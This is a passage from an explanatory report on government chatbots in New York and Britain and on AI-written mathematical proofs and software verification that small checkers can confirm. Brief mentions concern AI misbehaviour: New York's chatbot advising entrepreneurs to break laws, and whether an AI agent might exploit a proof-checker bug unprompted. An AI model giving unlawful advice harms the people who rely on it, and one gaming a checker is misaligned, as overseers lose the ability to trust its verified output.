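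New York City's auditors and its technology office disagreed about how much of the chatbot's feedback was negative. People asked it more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). Only 70 people rated an answer, and 50 of those ratings were negative, so the auditors put negative feedback at 71%. The technology office put it at around 2.25%, which is roughly the 50 negative ratings divided by all the questions. The auditors' figure is probably too high, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating, while the city's would be accurate only if everyone who left no rating was satisfied.

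The office also claimed more than 95% accuracy. The auditors found that it had left some questions out of the total, and that counting them all would have put accuracy for August between 84.8% and 92.7%. Even those figures leave out answers that the office had marked as having "Room for Improvement". When the auditors asked twice where a restaurant could put its rubbish, the chatbot first replied that it had no information and then gave a detailed answer. It also failed to answer a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that such failures could most affect people who speak English as a second language.

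The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000. The running costs are unclear, and the AI Now Institute (2024) told the city council that the city's master agreement with Microsoft was not in the public record. If people had asked questions at the 2025 rate throughout the chatbot's 28 months online, $600,000 would come to about $19 per question.

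In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to NYC.gov. Mamdani presented the decision as a saving but admitted that it could not close the city's $12 billion budget gap. Scrapping the chatbot was also partly a political display. A member of his transition team had suggested it after reading the press reports, so the published errors contributed to the decision, but only after 22 months and a change of mayor.

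### More than two years of tests in Britain

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) runs GOV.UK, the national government's website. GDS built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and did not offer it to the general public until March 2026.

One of GDS's sample questions is "I've just had a baby, do you know what help I can get?" *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the software handles such a request, using RAG with extra controls. An LLM first decides whether the message is a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer. If guidance can answer it, the software looks for sections of GOV.UK pages that are close to the question in meaning, favouring current, authoritative ones. An LLM then writes an answer with links, under instructions to use only those sections. The answer goes through a separate check before the user sees it.

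GDS invited 1,000 people to try an early version of the chatbot in late 2023. It reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that most of them liked it, but that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK and included a few hallucinations. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. That trust was built on pages written by people, and users extended it to the chatbot before its accuracy had been established. GDS held back a wider release and kept testing.

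| Stage | People | Questions | Found it useful | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited, 157 surveyed | Not reported | Nearly 70% | Just under 65% |
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | Not reported | Not reported |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641, of whom 45 surveyed | 2,670 | 73% | 64% |
| Quiet release in the app, March to May 2026 | Over 7,800 | Over 15,000 | Not reported | Not reported |

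GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools grade the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the "inaccurate" answers are correct but incomplete. New York's accuracy figures overlap with Britain's 90%, but New York used a looser standard, so the two chatbots probably differed more in accuracy than the percentages suggest.

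GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get a wrong or incomplete one and 12 get none.

Users were no more satisfied in 2025 than in 2023. That might mean they couldn't see the improvement in accuracy, but with only 45 responses, the 64% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Speed may also have mattered. The average answer takes 10.7 seconds, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster ones. GDS kept the slower model because it considers accuracy most important. Unlike the companies in the two-firm model, GDS has no direct rival for its role, so it could accept the delay more easily.

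GDS announced the chatbot's full launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that week and that they had to opt in to the chatbot. In August GDS still called the chatbot "an experimental AI tool" in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). GDS had planned to start testing it across the GOV.UK website later in 2026, but it does not appear to have launched there by early December.

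### Do people find the right page?

A chatbot that answers 79% of questions accurately could still be an improvement if people often fail to find the right page. GDS used to test twice a year how well people could find what they needed on GOV.UK. In one round, described in *Is GOV.UK getting easier to use* (2016), 250 people at home each tried five of the ten most popular tasks, such as finding a contact number for the driving licence agency, and GDS recorded how many succeeded.

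Accurate pages on GOV.UK did not always help users. *What we learned from the 5th round of GOV.UK benchmarking* (2017) describes a woman who searched for passport renewal times, clicked on driving licence renewal times and never noticed the difference. In the seventh round, people had to find out how much extra Universal Credit, a welfare payment, someone could get for looking after a disabled parent. Many ended up on guidance about a different benefit, Carer's Allowance, and that guidance did not mention Universal Credit. GDS describes these failures in *What we learned from the 7th round of GOV.UK benchmarking* (2018) but gives no success rates.

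GDS's transparency record, *DSIT: GOV.UK site search* (2025), gives more recent figures for the site's own search engine, which people use more than 4 million times a month. They rephrase about one search in four and click on nothing in about one in five. Some people who click on nothing may have read what they needed in the list of results, so these figures don't measure failure directly.

The search engine has also improved. In November 2023 GDS hired Google to supply one that matches meaning as well as keywords, and Google reports that 14% more users now click through to relevant results. It sends people to text that officials wrote, but it accepts only 50 characters, so the question about the new baby, which has 54, is too long.

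GDS has not published a comparison of the chatbot with the search engine. When readers asked for one in January 2024, GDS's lead data scientist, Matthew Gregory, replied that it had not made one because its existing measures of search were unsuitable. In the later website pilot, 99 people each tried five timed tasks with the chatbot, a method close to that of the old tests. A second group doing the same tasks with only the ordinary website would have provided the comparison.

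Such a test should count different kinds of failure separately. Suppose 100 people use the website, and 70 find the right page, 25 give up and 5 rely on the wrong page. Compared with that, the chatbot's 79, 12 and 9 would mean that nine more people get an accurate answer and four more get a wrong one. People who give up know they still need help and can phone, but people who believe a wrong answer don't know they need help.

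New York also had alternatives. The Comptroller found that city websites such as NYC311 had covered business rules before MyCity, and that much of the new portal consisted of renamed older sites. Neither the auditors nor the city seems to have measured how often business owners found the right rule on the older sites, so those sites may have failed many people too. But when staff correct a web page, every later reader sees the same corrected text.

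### Why the governments wanted chatbots

British ministers emphasised savings and convenience. A government press release from May 2026, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, points to 80,000 pages of guidance and call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day. It cites research suggesting the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. During the seven weeks of its quiet release, the chatbot handled only about 300 questions a day, so large savings were still a forecast.

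The old site was hard to use, as GDS's own tests had found years before ChatGPT. GDS also cites figures from the regulator Ofcom showing that 54% of adults use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. It reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on questions about government than widely used commercial assistants, but doesn't give their scores. If people are going to ask a chatbot anyway, an official one that keeps to official pages may give them better answers.

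Politicians also wanted something to show off to voters, which fits the prestige argument discussed earlier. Allen's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* reports that Adams said people would come to watch what New York was doing, and that the city promoted its chatbot as the first citywide use of such technology. The British press release calls GOV.UK Chat "the most comprehensive government-built chat tool in the world". GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes the project as one of the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a set of showcase projects.

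There is less evidence that suppliers' marketing drove either decision. Microsoft declined to discuss its role in New York. GDS tested a range of models, including open-source ones, and moved from OpenAI's to Anthropic's. GDS says it chose the most accurate model that was fast enough, as a buyer should if it can measure quality for itself. Google's promotion of its search engine also shows that a supplier can market a list of official pages as impressive AI.

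### Buyers without shareholders

The two chatbots show that an organisation may want generative answers even when it has no shareholders to please. New York behaved like the firms in earlier sections, launching early, making large claims and keeping a faulty product online after outsiders had published its errors. Other governments have since followed. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that Singapore was testing a chatbot for official information in August 2026. The United States launched America.gov that September with Google's help. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources but can't yet file applications, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

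But investors may have influenced these governments indirectly. They paid for much of the development of the models that governments rent, and for the publicity that made chatbots seem like the modern way to answer questions. An elected mayor, like a chief executive, also needs approval from people who can't check the product. Public bodies are therefore not clear examples of organisations without market pressure.

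Britain and New York also differed greatly, although neither had shareholders. GDS held its chatbot back because of the errors it measured and then published an accuracy figure, which Alphabet and Amazon have not done for their comparable products. The Open Home Foundation, which has no investors either, kept fixed commands for simple requests. Whether an organisation tests its product and acts on the results seems to matter at least as much as who owns the organisation.

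Two cases aren't enough to distinguish investor pressure from a general taste for impressive technology, especially since one of them became known because it failed. A better study would compare public and investor-owned organisations that do the same job, such as American hospitals or electricity companies. Researchers could record when each one launched a chatbot, what it had tested beforehand and how long it took to fix known errors. If the investor-owned ones launched sooner, tested less and took longer to fix errors, even after adjusting for size and budget, that would be good evidence of investor pressure. If the two groups behaved alike, the more likely explanation would be a shared taste for the technology or its real usefulness.

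## Proofs and software that a small program can check

People can rely on an opaque model's output if a small program they understand can check it. In 2026 several AI companies competed by releasing mathematical proofs and software guarantees that outsiders could check on their own computers. These releases are the best evidence against the claim that markets push firms toward work that is hard to verify.

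### A two-line proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that if two claims *p* and *q* both hold, then *q* and *p* both hold, and it names the assumption *h*. The second line proves this by taking the second half of *h*, which establishes *q*, and then the first half, which establishes *p*. The kernel compares these with what the statement requires and accepts the proof. If an LLM had put the halves in their original order, the kernel would have rejected the proof because *p* would have been where the statement requires *q*.

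The checker's verdict doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an LLM can hallucinate nonsense in a proof without doing harm, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Failed attempts use computing time, but nobody has to read them.

Software can also check proofs quickly. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the first proof of that theorem, from 1995, was 129 pages long and took people months to verify. One of Lean's newer checkers verifies all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Mathlib contained over 270,000 theorems by June 2026, according to slides from Lean (2026).

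Checking very long proofs requires bigger computers. In September 2026 Anthropic published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written in 11 days. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes running out of memory when he tried to check it on his own machine. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

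### A false proof that passed

The kernel is software too, and it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because of a missing check.

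A second checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knew of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel had missed. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, the copy of nanoda was a week old and had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers released their own fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

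*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has since gained four more checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, together with a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so con-leche and that kernel are not fully independent. A version of con-leche in another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs the original.

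In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, reports that mathematicians used con-leche that November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

People still have to trust the checker, but experts can examine a few small programs very thoroughly, and every proof those programs check benefits from that work. When an LLM answers legal questions, experts have to check each new answer separately.

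### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all of them, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles.

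In October 2026 the start-up Axiom Math released a complete Lean version. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of code. Translating the articles into Lean exposed many errors in them. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

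The most serious gap was in a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a 1986 argument by Walter relied on a claim that fails for one group, PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon, two experts on the classification, to prove a new theorem that fills the gap. The classification still holds, but the flawed argument had stood in the literature for 40 years, so a proof that people can read has not necessarily been checked properly.

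Someone still has to confirm that Axiom proved the right statement. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of code contain the relevant definitions, including those of the 26 exceptions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the exceptions carefully. Reading the definitions at 30 seconds a line would take about 47 hours. The checker saves nearly all of the labour, because reading all 43.1 million lines at that speed would take about 180 working years.

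The proof is evidence that the definitions are right, and Buzzard considers it by far the strongest evidence. If the list had left out a group by mistake, the theorem would be false and Lean should accept no proof of it. The opposite mistake, making the list too broad, would be harder to notice. If one entry accidentally covered every finite group, the theorem would be true and easy to prove, but worthless.

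### What Anthropic proved about 123 libraries

Software companies can use the same method to rule out some bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, presents proofs by Claude about 123 open-source libraries, which are free software that other programs build on. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs small test programs on random inputs to find crashes.

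A proof can cover every possible input at once, while random testing covers only a tiny share of them. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that programmers wrote into the code as a safeguard). The proofs apply to code compiled for one type of chip, RISC-V, and running in a mathematical model of that chip and the Linux operating system.

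Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, and prepared fixes. One bug was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

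These proofs show only that the libraries don't crash, not that their results are correct. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square would pass if it didn't crash. The proofs also don't cover code that the test programs never run, or the versions compiled for the chips in most laptops and phones. In one case, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard.

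The narrower guarantee is still valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. It is also far more precise than "hallucination-free", since anyone can read what Anthropic promised and rerun the check.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released a much larger and less thoroughly checked body of work on 6 October 2026. Its 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with some Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)).

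None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, according to Buzzard. A kernel would almost certainly have caught the mistake if OpenAI had translated the argument into Lean. But the withdrawals are weak evidence on whether the manuscripts with code are more accurate overall, because all three came from a single error. Since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, the error would probably have been in that group even if Lean made no difference.

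Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main claim. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code did not state the main theorem. One paper's main result would settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

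OpenAI published its mathematics manuscripts before finishing the checks. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it wrote that it wanted to enable further progress, and promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI chose to release what it had while some of the Lean proofs were incomplete. An association of mathematicians that opposes AI's growing role in the subject called the release of so many documents at once a display of power rather than scholarship, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, and that a spokesperson described corrections as part of an iterative process.

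Mathematicians routinely share papers before anyone has checked them, so early release is weak evidence of market pressure. The scale of this release is stronger evidence. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but an expert who needed a week to check each manuscript would take about 14 years to get through them all. OpenAI could have led with the fully checked results and held back the rest. Publishing everything produced a more impressive number and left much of the checking to others, though no known internal document shows that this was the reason.

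### What investors pay for checked output

Some start-ups make checked output their main selling point. Harmonic raised $100 million in July 2025 and another $120 million that November, at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Axiom raised $64 million in its first round that autumn. Both told investors that they were building AI to do mathematics that a computer could check, and that software would be a later market. Harmonic's co-founder Tudor Achim told TechCrunch that the company guaranteed its product would not hallucinate in the quantitative subjects it supports.

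Harmonic's promise resembles LexisNexis's, but Harmonic's customers can test more of it by running a proof checker. In the two-firm model, a firm profits from reliability only if nearly all users can recognise it, and a free checker lets them do so. A checked proof is also a good signal, because a firm with a weak model can copy the advertising but can't produce a valid proof of a hard theorem.

When a customer asks a question in ordinary English, software has to translate it into Lean, and the guarantee doesn't cover that translation. If the translation is wrong, the answer is wrong even if the proof is flawless.

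Investors do fund checkable products, but they have put little money into them. The three funding rounds come to about 0.1% of the venture capital that went to AI firms in 2025, though the true share is higher because other start-ups also sell verification. Investors also valued Harvey, the legal start-up, at more than five times as much as Harmonic. Harvey already had many law firms as paying customers, so the difference probably reflects the size of the market rather than a preference for answers that are hard to check.

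Companies in this market still face pressure to impress. 虎嗅网 celebrated Axiom's proof for having more lines than Linux or the Chromium browser, although a shorter proof would be better in almost every way. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven Lean experts, including Buzzard, warned that formalizing everything as quickly as possible would waste resources and probably do lasting damage. Axiom put more weight on usefulness in its next release, in November. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents 16 million lines of algebraic geometry as a library that others can build on.

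### A checked proof of the wrong statement

Buzzard gives an example of how a formal statement can go wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no three positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the obvious type of number to use also includes zero, and a version of the theorem that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, and only a person who knows what Fermat meant will see the problem. This mistake does little harm, since a false statement has no valid proof, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove could go unnoticed.

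A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They found that the Lean proof did not follow the written one. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but readers of the written proof may be learning from steps that nobody has checked.

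Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result concerns the hardest possible cases, so it doesn't predict how often translations fail in practice. An author can often settle an ambiguity by answering one question.

Business rules are usually vaguer than mathematics. Claude could prove that a program exactly follows the airline's badly worded clause on delays, described at the start, and the program would still deny compensation to passengers the airline meant to pay.

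Some business questions can be stated precisely. Amazon uses Lean to verify the design of Cedar, a language for rules about who may open which files. A shop could similarly prove that its software never refunds more than the customer paid. But nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary or good medical advice, and nobody can prove that a borrower will repay a loan. For these questions, a firm can at most prove things about the software around the model, such as the fixed steps in Salesforce's agents.
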